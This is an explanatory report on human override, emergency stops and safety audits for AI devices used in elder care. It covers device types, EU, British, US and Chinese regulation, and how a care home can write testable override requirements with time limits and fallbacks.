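# Human override, emergency stops and safety audits for clinical AI in elder care

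## The AI devices used in elder care, and what it means to override, stop and audit them

Hospitals and care homes use artificial intelligence (AI) to lift, monitor, medicate, advise and talk to older people. Some of these systems are machines with motors, and others are software on a nurse's screen. Human override is a person's power to reject or reverse what such a system does. An emergency stop halts a machine, a suspension takes software out of use, and a safety audit checks whether these controls work. Much of the vocabulary comes from factories, where the person beside the machine is usually a healthy adult who can step back, while a care home resident may be hanging in the machine's sling and unable to get away.

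In an invented example of an ordinary night in a care home, a care worker is moving a resident from bed to wheelchair with a powered lifting device when the woman's arm catches on the bed rail. The worker has perhaps a second to act, and she needs a button within reach that halts the motors. In another room, a fall detector sounds for the fourth time over a man who has only turned over in bed. She can dismiss the alarm or switch the detector off, but switching it off means somebody has to check on him until morning. Meanwhile, medication software recommends stopping another resident's sleeping tablets. Whether the nurse accepts or rejects the recommendation, no machine moves or sounds an alarm. To control the software, she has to know enough to disagree with it, have the authority to do so, and record her disagreement for the doctor.

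### Five groups of device, by the harm they can do

Researchers tend to sort care technology by what it is. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, separate socially assistive, assistive, teleoperated and service robots from ambient sensors, and remark that the categories often overlap. For questions of control it is more useful to ask how a device could hurt someone, because that settles how fast a person must act and what has to happen afterwards. (The law sorts devices differently again, largely by the use that the manufacturer states.)

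Devices that move people can crush, drop or tip them within seconds. The ALTA Platform, in use at Bruyère Health in Ottawa, rolls under a patient and slides them sideways between a bed and a stretcher or imaging table. Machine-learning models and fixed rules check the scene before each step, and the platform can detect collisions. According to the University of Ottawa's *Robotic Platform Eases Patient Transfers at Bruyère Health*, one trained staff member now does at the push of a button what used to take two or three. This makes stops harder to plan, because the extra staff may no longer be nearby if the platform halts halfway.

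Robots that carry people in their arms are further from use. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report what they believe to be the first time a humanoid robot has moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and some repeats of the same pre-computed movement failed. Holding a 50 kg person would require about 375 newton-metres of torque from each of the robot's shoulder motors, which are rated for 220.

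Other devices deliver treatment automatically, such as an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose or a bed that turns its occupant to prevent pressure sores. *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that an exhibitor showed such a bed at a public showcase in Seoul in September 2026, but a showcase is no evidence of how the bed performs over months of nightly use. Harm from these devices can be slow and easy to miss, as when a bed fails to turn its occupant and the only sign is reddened skin some hours later. Stopping the device also stops the treatment, so somebody must take over by hand.

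A sensor that monitors residents and raises alarms can endanger them by missing a fall, or by raising so many false alarms that staff stop checking. Six care homes in Dorset, England, piloted acoustic sensors from the company Ally Cares. The Local Government Association's *Dorset Council*, a case study of the pilot, describes a plan for 184 units, each with a microphone and an infrared sensor. The system builds a profile of a resident's usual behaviour over two weeks, then alerts staff through an app when it detects something unusual. Falls dropped by 49.2% after installation, according to BCP Council's *acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026).

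That figure needs some caution because the homes volunteered, needed strong Wi-Fi and digital care records to qualify, and were compared only with their own past. *Reducing falls in care homes*, from the English research collaboration ARC East Midlands, reports that Action Falls, a programme of staff training and risk checklists, cut falls by 43% in a randomised controlled trial. A home might therefore get much of the benefit without a sensor. Hospitals are also adopting fall alerts. Emory, a health system in the US state of Georgia, has extended them to five hospitals after a pilot reported fewer falls, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026).

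Advice from software affects a resident only if staff act on it, so much depends on how readily they accept it without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias. MedSafer, a Canadian program, lists medicines that an older person might do better without. The evidence for it is mixed, though one of the researchers behind it argues in McGill University's *Researchers say their software could become a new standard of care* that it should be standard for older adults. Consultant360 reports that in their trial in five long-term care homes in New Brunswick, residents whose reviews included the software's reports were more likely to stop taking at least one unsuitable medicine. But Drug Topics (2025) notes that falls were statistically higher in that group. The homes switched to the software one after another, so changes over time may explain part of the difference.

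The review *Polypharmacy in Older Adults* describes a larger trial of 5,698 older patients in 11 Canadian hospitals. More patients also came off an unsuitable medicine in this trial, but there was no significant drop in adverse drug events over 30 days. An advisory tool can therefore change what staff do without making residents safer.

Newer advisory tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran one on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. It flagged every patient who had a medication problem and wrongly flagged about one in six of those who had none. But it got all the problems and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients. Failures of context, such as applying a standard guideline to a patient it did not suit, outnumbered factual errors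 six to one. The model dates from August 2025 and a single clinician did the grading, so the percentages will not carry over to current products, but the same kinds of failure turned up in the other models the team tried.

Devices that talk to residents often do so without a staff member checking the output first. At the Shenzhen Nursing Home in southern China, a small robot named Wukong listens to residents' stories and offers a few words of comfort, while other robots recite poetry or play chess, according to Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?*. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a robot in a New Hampshire apartment that prompts a 59-year-old man with dementia to eat, drink and exercise. A resident may believe a wrong answer, follow a bad prompt or come to prefer the robot's company without staff hearing any of the exchange.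 Talking robots can also cause bodily injury. AP notes that a humanoid that trips is a physical danger to people who cannot move quickly.

### What the terms mean

An override is a person's act of rejecting, changing or reversing an AI system's output or action. It is the broadest of these terms, covering both a nurse who declines a suggestion and a worker who reverses a lift. An emergency stop is a control that a person operates to halt a dangerous machine at once. A protective stop occurs when the machine halts itself because a sensor or limit has tripped. Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power. After any halt, the system should be in a safe state, which is a condition that leaves the person at no unacceptable risk. Care then continues by another method, called the fallback, until the system returns to use.

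Audits, inspections and monitoring provide evidence about a system. An audit is a documented examination of the system, its controls and their use against requirements set beforehand. An inspection is narrower and checks the condition of one device or room on one day, though care regulators also call their visits inspections. Monitoring means collecting data on how a system performs while people are using it. In a safety plan, the term refers to monitoring a fall detector itself, rather than the detector's monitoring of residents.

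| Term | Lifting device | Fall detector | Medication adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Worker returns the resident to bed instead of finishing the transfer | Worker dismisses an alarm, or checks a resident without one | Nurse or doctor rejects or changes a suggestion |
| Emergency stop | Button that halts the motors | None, since nothing moves | None; the home suspends the software |
| Protective stop | Device halts on detecting a collision | Detector goes out of service after a failed self-test and alerts staff | Software withholds advice when the medicines list is incomplete |
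| Safe state | Resident has firm support and a manual way down | Staff know the detector is off and have begun checks | No suggestion can alter a prescription without a clinician |
| Fallback | Second worker and a manual hoist | Scheduled night rounds | Ordinary review by a pharmacist or doctor |
| Audit | Timed trial of stopping the lift and getting a volunteer down | Staged falls in real bedrooms, timed until help arrives | Test cases that include wrong advice |
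| Inspection | Straps, battery, access to the button | Sensor position, power, Wi-Fi | Software version, user permissions |
| Monitoring | Protective stops per week | False alarms and missed falls | Share of suggestions that staff reject |

Safe states cause the most trouble, because a halted machine can still do harm and this is easy to overlook. The humanoid robot in the mannequin trial has a protective stop. As Miller and colleagues explain, it halts when its zero-moment point, roughly the spot on the floor where its weight and motion balance, leaves the area between its points of support. That is sensible in a laboratory, but if the robot were holding a resident, the same halt would leave her in mid-air, in the arms of a machine that was about to tip over. A detector can fail without anyone noticing, because a bedroom with a dead sensor looks just like one where all is well.

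### Two meanings of human sovereignty

Some writers describe the aim of all these controls as human sovereignty over AI. This is not a settled legal term (the EU's AI Act uses "human oversight"), and it combines two claims, that staff keep authority over the machine and that older people keep authority over their own bodies. Cohen, Adler and Nissanholtz-Gannot (2026) support both in *A Multidisciplinary Model for Risk Management and Detection of Ageist Bias*, which proposes a conceptual model and explores it through a thought experiment about an intensive care unit. In their model, the attending clinician has the final say over irreversible treatment, while "human sovereignty over one's body" belongs to the older person and includes the freedom to make mistakes.

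Even if staff can stop a machine, the resident may never have agreed to it. In *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage*, Crowther and McGregor (2022) set out what the resident's authority would require in practice: accessible information about benefits and risks, a non-technological alternative, and the chance to change their mind later without their care suffering.

The Dorset pilot shows how demanding that last condition is. The Local Government Association says residents could withdraw consent at any time by turning the sensor off. But according to BCP Council, two thirds of the homes had cut their scheduled night checks, and half reported that residents slept better. If a resident in one of those homes turns her sensor off, she has neither the sensor nor the old checks unless the home brings them back for her. Her right to refuse the technology without losing care therefore depends on the home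 having staff free to check on her at night.

Protective features can also take authority away from the person they protect. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used conversational AI, interviewing 31 of them and learning about the other 14 from relatives and doctors. One man with mild impairment could not change the time of a reminder because the system required face recognition from a second person. Almost all the participants with mild impairment experienced some tension between safety and autonomy. For people with severe impairment, the same safeguards were more clearly useful and the tension was harder to see, which Meng and colleagues attribute to people's declining ability to notice or resist a restriction. A care home therefore cannot take a lack of complaints as agreement.

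### How a care home differs from a hospital

At night, a hospital typically has doctors in the building, an emergency team and a department that looks after the equipment, while a care home typically has a few care workers and perhaps a nurse, who have to telephone for any other help.

Mistakes are also more likely to harm residents. Falls account for 40% of hospital admissions from care homes nationally, according to ARC East Midlands, and for someone with fragile bones, getting down from a stopped lift in a hurry may do more damage than the fault that stopped it. A person with dementia may be unable to find a stop button, call out or explain what hurts, or may press the button for reasons that staff cannot work out. Standard advice is less likely to suit someone with several illnesses, and Normand and colleagues recorded failures that included applying it without regard to the individual.

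Staff shortages are a large part of why facilities want these devices, but they also leave fewer people on shift who could overrule one. Japan's care workforce shrank by about 29,000 in 2023, to 2.126 million, and grew by only 487 in 2024. Some estimates put the shortfall at about 590,000 workers by fiscal 2040. These figures come from 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on care robots. In the United States, 3.2 million paid home-care workers and some 63 million unpaid family carers support people in their own homes, according to research summarised by ConsumerAffairs. National totals probably understate the problem at night, when care homes have the fewest staff.

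Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call aged care an "extreme" setting for robots. Walkers, wheelchairs and hoists stand in the corridors, furniture moves, staff rotate, and technical support on site is limited. Care homes still have more support than private homes, since they have some access to maintenance teams and trained care staff can reset a device. Even so, the researchers conclude that recovering from a fault should not take technical expertise, and warn that staff may disable a system that adds to their workload, however capable it is. If a lift fails on a Friday night and only a visiting engineer can restart it, the home may have to rely on its fallback until Monday.

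## Working out which rules apply to the device and to the facility

The rules for a care device depend first on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the manufacturer states for it. Two robots with identical arms and motors can fall under different laws because one company sells its robot to help disabled people move and the other sells its robot to spare care workers' backs. The European Union has the most detailed rules on human control of AI, and a care home there can work out its position by answering four questions in order:

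1. What does the manufacturer say the product is for?
2. Does that use make it a medical device, machinery, both or neither?
3. Does its AI count as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence?
4. What does the home owe as the deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system?

### From the sales brochure to the risk class

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), manufacturers state a product's intended purpose in their instructions, technical documents and sales material. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a disclaimer ruling out high-risk uses will not be enough if the marketing encourages them, so a home has good reason to keep the brochure with the contract. The home's own use of the product also matters, because under Article 25 of the AI Act an organisation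 that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as recommending doses, can itself become the "provider", with the duties of a manufacturer.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, or compensating for a disability. Machinery is, roughly, a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves under power. Many care devices are both. Article 1(12) of the MDR requires a medical device that is also machinery to meet the safety requirements of machinery law wherever these are more specific than the MDR's own. Machinery law requires an emergency stop unless one would not reduce the risk. A powered lift will therefore normally need one whether or not its manufacturer sells it as a medical device.

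Whether the AI is high-risk depends on a different test, in Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Under that article, the AI in a medical device is high-risk only if it is either the device itself or a safety component of it, and the device also needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Most class I manufacturers certify their own products, while the higher classes need a notified body's approval.

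The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national experts, sets out which medical AI counts as high-risk in *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), guidance published by the European Commission. Its table puts AI in class IIa, IIb and III devices in the high-risk group. That group excludes both AI in ordinary class I devices and devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption.

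Patient hoists usually belong to class I, and software that drives a device takes that device's class. Software that informs treatment decisions belongs to class IIa or higher. Oddly, an AI that controls the hoist moving a resident between bed and chair may therefore not be high-risk, while a program that recommends stopping her sleeping tablets probably will be.

Annex III of the AI Act also lists uses that can make AI high-risk, whatever product contains it. Most concern matters such as policing, hiring and education, but the list includes triaging emergency patients and recognizing emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice. A companion robot that judges from a resident's voice whether she is sad can therefore count as high-risk even if it is not a medical device.

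### What manufacturers must build and what facilities must do

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what the manufacturer of a high-risk system has to make possible. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, the people assigned to this oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
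- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two points correspond to the override and the stop. The wording allows for software that has no physical button. It also legally requires the system to stop in a safe state, so a lifting robot that halts at once but leaves a resident hanging does not comply.

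Article 14 does not, however, set a time limit for stopping or specify where the control should be. The manufacturer can build safeguards into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. One company might design a lift that lowers its passenger gently after a stop, while another might write in the manual that a second worker must stand by with a manual hoist. Both could argue that their measures are proportionate to the risk, though the second depends on a worker whom many homes do not have at night. Article 14 also gives its powers to the people assigned to oversight, so a resident's right to stop the machine has to come from some other law.

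The meaning of oversight is itself unsettled. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) compared the AI Act with the MDR, using software that triages prostate scans as their example. They found that oversight could mean checking each output or making sure that the system as a whole works properly. Checking every output would cancel the time that the software saves, and clinicians may become less vigilant as their attention wears down. They favour matching the intensity of oversight to the system's autonomy, with a person reviewing uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest. This approach suits scans better than lifts, because a later check cannot undo a fall from a sling.

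Article 26 covers the deployer. As set out in the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), a hospital or care home must:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
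- monitor the system's operation;
- suspend use, and tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell staff and their representatives before it uses the system at work.

Article 26's requirements for "authority" and "support" are hard for a care home to meet at night. A care worker who has to telephone a manager before switching off a system arguably lacks the authority, and one who is alone with 30 residents arguably lacks the support. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it sets no minimum number of staff. A regulator could find a breach in a home that had named and trained an overseer but given her no time to oversee anything, but the text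 does not make that outcome certain.

Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, that manufacturers and deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching their duties. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for their obligations. They also list an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights among the duties for high-risk AI. But Article 27 of the Act requires that assessment for the uses in Annex III, and mainly from public bodies and private providers of public services, so a home does not have to carry one out just because it has a high-risk medical device.

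The MDR has no equivalent of either article. Its nearest provision, section 17(1) of Annex I, requires software to perform reliably and manufacturers to reduce the risks that follow from a single fault. Shojaei and colleagues read this as possibly implying an override, but note that it does not define an oversight duty. The law firm Bird & Bird reports that the MDCG guidance treats the two laws as broadly complementary on this point. That is fair for safe design, but the medication adviser can work as designed, without a fault, and still recommend the wrong thing for a particular resident. The AI Act protects the nurse's power to reject that recommendation, which the MDR does not mention.

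### What changed in July 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Guidance written before the change, including that of Dennstädt and colleagues, still gives August 2026 as the deadline.

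The regulation also narrowed what counts as a "safety component". A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify. However, a manufacturer cannot escape the rules just by describing its lifting software as a convenience, because under another clause AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. The Commission's draft guidelines, which appeared before the regulation was adopted, illustrate the distinction with gas appliances. AI that improves combustion is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, whereas AI that only schedules the heating is not. Software that plans a lifting robot's movements is like the combustion AI, because an error could make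 the robot drop someone.

The regulation moved machinery to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, where most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's law on the safety of machines, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the product itself, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Article 26 is not on that list. A manufacturer will therefore have to make a robot that people can oversee, but the AI Act will not oblige the care home to give anyone the training and authority to do so. Any such duty will have to come from general employment and health-and-safety law.

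A high-risk system first sold before the new duties start is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. If a company sells its first fall-prediction system in June 2028, a care home that buys an identical one in 2031 will have a new device under the old rules. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the home is also exempt from Article 26. However, manufacturers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A municipal care home may therefore come under the rules while a private home with the same system does not.

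Deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the July changes removed any suggestion that they must guarantee a particular level. The Act's bans are also in force, including one on AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. That ban could apply to a companion robot that talks a confused resident into buying things.

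### One set of rules for medical devices, or two

Medical devices did not get the exemption that machinery got, so from August 2028 a device with high-risk AI must comply with both the MDR and the AI Act. The trade association MedTech Europe wanted a single route through the MDR. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the existing rules are already rigorous, and that a second layer adds complexity and may delay patients' access to new technology without improving safety. The European Parliament took a similar view, but the Council, which represents national governments, wanted parallel rules and prevailed. The association also notes that industrial AI won its exemption after pressure from Germany.

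Shojaei and colleagues offer some independent support for the association's position on the burden. They describe duplicated and ambiguous obligations, and warn that continuous document updates and repeated assessments can disrupt clinical work. The burden may be much heavier for a small manufacturer of care software than for a large maker of scanners. If the small manufacturer leaves the market, homes may use general-purpose chatbots that nobody has assessed for care.

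The argument for applying the AI Act alongside the MDR is that the MDR leaves gaps. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes the AI Act as a complement that covers risks particular to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. Applying both laws also involves less duplication than it may seem, because the MDR assessment will include the AI requirements and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents for both. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where AI Act requirements can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, and it would be hard to use on Article 14 because the MDR has no oversight duty that could replace it.

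For elder care, the deployer's duties seem the strongest reason to keep the AI Act applicable. A revised MDR could absorb Article 14 without much loss, because both are addressed to manufacturers. But as the move of machinery shows, the home's obligation to give someone the authority to stop the device can get lost in such a change. MedTech Europe has named the current revision of the MDR as its next opportunity to press for a single route. Whether a single route would weaken human control depends largely on whether the duties in Article 26 move to the MDR too.

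### Three devices in one care home

Suppose a private care home in the EU has a transfer robot, a fall detector and a companion robot. The table shows the stop duties in December 2026 and August 2028, assuming for 2028 that the model is too new to be exempt. Two of the devices appear twice because their duties depend on the sales claims made for them.

| Device and sales claim | Legal position | Stop duty in December 2026 | Stop duty in August 2028 |
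|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer robot, sold to help people with limited mobility | Probably a class I medical device, and also machinery; AI not high-risk | Emergency stop, from machinery law by way of the MDR | The same |
| Transfer robot, sold to reduce lifting by staff | Machinery; AI high-risk if its safety functions need outside assessment | Emergency stop, from machinery law | The same, plus requirements modelled on Article 14 if the AI is high-risk |
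| Fall detector, sold to alert staff | Neither medical device nor machinery; AI not high-risk | None | None |
| Fall detector, sold to predict falls for clinical decisions | Medical device of class IIa or higher; AI high-risk | None specific; the MDR covers the consequences of faults | Stop or similar procedure under Article 14; duty to suspend under Article 26 |
| Companion robot that reads emotions from voice or face | High-risk under Annex III; also machinery if it has powered moving parts | Emergency stop for the moving parts, where it would reduce the risk | The same, plus Articles 14 and 26, which apply from December 2027 |

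Machinery law, rather than any rule about AI, already requires that the transfer robot can be stopped. The 2006 Machinery Directive applies through 19 January 2027, and the Machinery Regulation replaces it the next day. The home has a separate duty as an employer. National laws based on the EU's Work Equipment Directive require it to provide equipment that workers can stop completely and safely, with an emergency stop where the hazard calls for one. This duty applies whichever way the manufacturer sells the robot.

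It is less certain which rules will apply to the transfer robot's AI in 2028. If the robot is a class I medical device, its AI stays outside the high-risk rules. If it is only machinery, its AI is high-risk when the robot needs outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires that assessment for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour". Many manufacturers freeze their models before sale, and it is debatable whether a frozen model fits that description. A home that wants a tested override for the robot's AI would do better to require one in the contract than to wait for the law to do so.

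A fall detector that only alerts staff fits none of the categories, even though people's safety depends on it. The Commission's draft guidelines count detecting dangerous situations as a safety function, but that makes AI high-risk only when it is part of a product that needs outside assessment on safety grounds. The detector's Wi-Fi may bring it under radio law, but under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an assessment needed only because of radio interference does not count. The resident may be the only person with a legal power to turn the detector off. If the home relies on her consent to process her data, EU data protection law lets her withdraw that consent at any time. If the home relies on another legal ground, she may have to object instead, and the home can sometimes refuse.

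The companion robot is the device least likely to break a bone, but it faces the most AI duties, because Annex III covers emotion recognition in any product. Moving machinery to its own regime does not change this, since the move affects only AI that is high-risk as part of a product. The same robot would probably not be high-risk if it chatted without reading emotions from faces or voices. Since August 2026, its manufacturer has had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and a home that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The home must also keep the robot from reading staff emotions, because the AI Act bans that in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons.

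### Great Britain and the United States

Great Britain has no general AI law, so the duty to provide a stop comes from older rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software, under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Machinery manufacturers must fit emergency stops under 2008 regulations that follow the EU's directive. The facility's most direct duty comes from the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, which require employers to provide readily accessible emergency stop controls where appropriate, unless the hazard and the normal stopping time make them unnecessary. Separate 1998 regulations cover lifting equipment.

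In England, the Care Quality Commission registers and inspects hospitals and care homes, and it can take enforcement action. Providers must make sure that their care equipment is safe and that staff use it safely. Registration is compulsory, so private accreditation plays a much smaller part than in America. NHS England's clinical-safety standards add formal duties for software manufacturers and the organisations that deploy their software. None of these rules mentions a right to override AI, but an inspector could reasonably treat a lift that staff do not know how to stop as unsafe equipment.

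In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including powered patient lifts. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the FDA's authority, provided that the software is for health professionals who can independently review the basis of each recommendation. Software that advises on medication may therefore avoid FDA review partly because a nurse or doctor is supposed to be able to disagree with it. The FDA does not control whether the facility gives them time to do so.

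Federal rules require nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, to keep mechanical, electrical and patient-care equipment in safe operating condition and to supervise residents adequately to prevent accidents. Hospitals have similar duties for equipment. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect workers, but not residents, from recognised serious hazards.

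The Joint Commission, a private body, accredits hospitals and nursing homes. Accreditation is voluntary, but its standards carry considerable weight in hospitals, which can use it to show that they meet most of Medicare's conditions. The government still inspects accredited nursing homes. The Joint Commission has also published optional guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. In 2021, the FDA, the MHRA and Canada's regulator issued principles for machine learning in medical devices. These are also optional, and they advise manufacturers to look at how the human and the AI perform together. A US nursing home can therefore ignore all the published advice on overriding AI without breaking a federal rule, as long as its equipment and supervision are safe.

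### China's proposed standard for humanoid robots

China may become the first country to require a one-click control that turns off a robot's emotional behaviour. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. A Xinhua report by 周 and 张 (2026), *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, lists elder care among the standard's intended settings. The standard would also require robots to keep reminding people that they are interacting with a robot, limit "excessive" emotional companionship and forbid robots from inducing emotional dependence.

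That control switches off the robot's emotional mode. It is not an emergency stop, since a robot in the middle of a lift could leave that mode and carry on lifting. Rules on the motors would fit better in the separate standards on mechanical and electrical safety, which are among eight others that the ministry proposed at the same time. A buyer could easily mistake a "one-click off" feature in a brochure for one that halts the machine.

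The ministry has not yet issued a draft of the standard. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) stresses that the notice only proposes the project, is open for comment from 3 to 9 December, and puts nothing into force. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting is expected to take 18 months, which would mean mid-2028 at the earliest. The manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part. Production is moving faster than the rules, and Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026.

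The plan would require the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, which would be difficult to apply in care homes. A robot that lifts or washes people can hardly avoid such contact, and a resident with severe dementia may be unable to confirm. If a care worker may confirm for her, her protection depends on that worker, but if nobody may, the robot cannot help the people who need the most lifting. Switching off the emotional mode could also distress a resident who has come to regard the robot as a friend, so staff would need some idea of what to do next.

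A government pilot in China is already putting elder-care robots into use. *关于开展智能养老服务机器人结对攻关与场景应用试点工作的通知*, a notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Civil Affairs, sets out trials of at least six months each between 2025 and 2027. To join the pilot, developers of robots for communities and care homes must test at least 20 units in at least 20 communities or 20 care homes, and developers of robots for private use must test in at least 200 households. A care home that buys a robot outside the pilot does not have to run a trial first.

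## Writing the override requirement: who may overrule the AI, how fast and with what record

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop, but its oversight duties don't specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the stop fails or comes too late. *The Law of Stop* (2026) sets out these omissions and concludes that oversight is the wrong starting point for a law on stopping AI. A care home buying a device this year cannot wait for a better law. Until late 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), only contracts are likely to settle whether a human can actually take over, and for AI in medical devices the wait lasts until August 2028. The contract and the home's own procedures therefore need a requirement precise enough to show when a device or a night shift fails to meet it.

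### A requirement that can fail

"Staff can override the system at any time" is a bad requirement, because almost nothing that happens could prove it false. Suppose a home writes it about a bed that turns its occupant. One night the bed traps a resident's arm against the rail, and the worker needs ten minutes to get there and find the switch. She has overridden the system, as promised, and the resident has an injured arm. A better version, with invented figures, might read:

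> If the bed traps or presses on any part of a resident while turning her, the worker carrying the alarm handset must stop it, and anyone else present may. Nobody needs permission. Within two minutes of first contact, the bed must be level and still, with nothing pressing on the resident. Two workers then turn her by hand at the times in her care plan until the maintenance lead returns the bed to use. The bed records the times of the alarm and the stop. Before the shift ends, the worker with the handset adds who stopped the bed, why, and how the resident was.

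A tester can now identify a failure by the home on the trigger, the person, the action, the time limit, the resulting state, the fallback or the record. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) lists user roles, training, escalation criteria, override procedures and documentation among the contents of an oversight protocol. A home could write all of those down without committing to how quickly an override must take effect or to a safe position for the resident.

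The trigger has to be something a worker can see or hear at the time. "If the bed malfunctions" is unsuitable because she may learn of the malfunction from an engineer a week later. The wording about the person separates who must act from who may act, because people tend to neglect shared duties. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested their template for documenting oversight on a hiring system and found that two designated overseers could each leave the job to the other.

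*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends making the override control as quick to reach and as easy to use as an emergency stop, but adds that no empirical study has yet derived such requirements. A care home therefore has no published figure to copy and will have to time its own staff.

The fallback in the example needs two workers. A home with only one carer on the corridor has to specify where the second will come from, or the requirement fails because that carer can't start the fallback alone.

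Records can also deter people from using the override, since a worker who expects her manager to count her overrides may make fewer of them. But a change in how often doctors override a system may point to a fault, so Khan and Saeed want facilities to monitor the rate. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill on AI that supports clinical decisions, would prohibit sharing override data about a named professional or a group small enough to identify its members, with exceptions for legal proceedings and for explaining a decision to the patient. When only one carer is on duty, the time of a stop is enough to identify her. A home could keep the full entry in the resident's care record and give managers only monthly totals for the whole building.

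### Less time than the harm takes

The two-minute limit comes from a simple condition. A person's stop protects the resident only if:

*noticing + deciding + reaching the control + acting + halting < time until harm*

Halting here means arriving at the safe state. For the bed, that includes letting go of the arm, because a bed that merely freezes goes on pressing. (How far a machine travels after someone presses the button is a matter for the hardware.)

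In this example, one carer covers a 36-metre corridor at night, and the bed is in the room at the far end. She walks at 1.2 metres a second, the bed sends an alarm to her handset, and a trapped arm is injured after 150 seconds. The 120-second limit leaves a margin of 30 seconds before injury. All these figures are invented, and a real home should get the time until harm from the manufacturer's risk analysis.

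| Step (seconds) | Carer free at the desk | Carer washing someone she can leave after 40 seconds | Carer supporting someone she cannot leave for three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Decide | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reach the control | 30 | 70 | 210 |
| Act | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Halt and release | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 105 | 245 |
| Within 120 seconds? | Yes | Yes | No |

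The three totals average 138 seconds, less than the 150 seconds the harm takes, but the resident in the last column still comes to harm. A home should therefore test the worst situation it expects on a normal night, such as supporting someone who cannot stand alone.

A stop on the handset would save the carer the walk and cut the total to 35 seconds. But she would not be able to see the bed, so the bed's own mechanism would have to release the arm. Other solutions are a protective stop that works without her, or a rule that the bed turns only while a worker is in the room.

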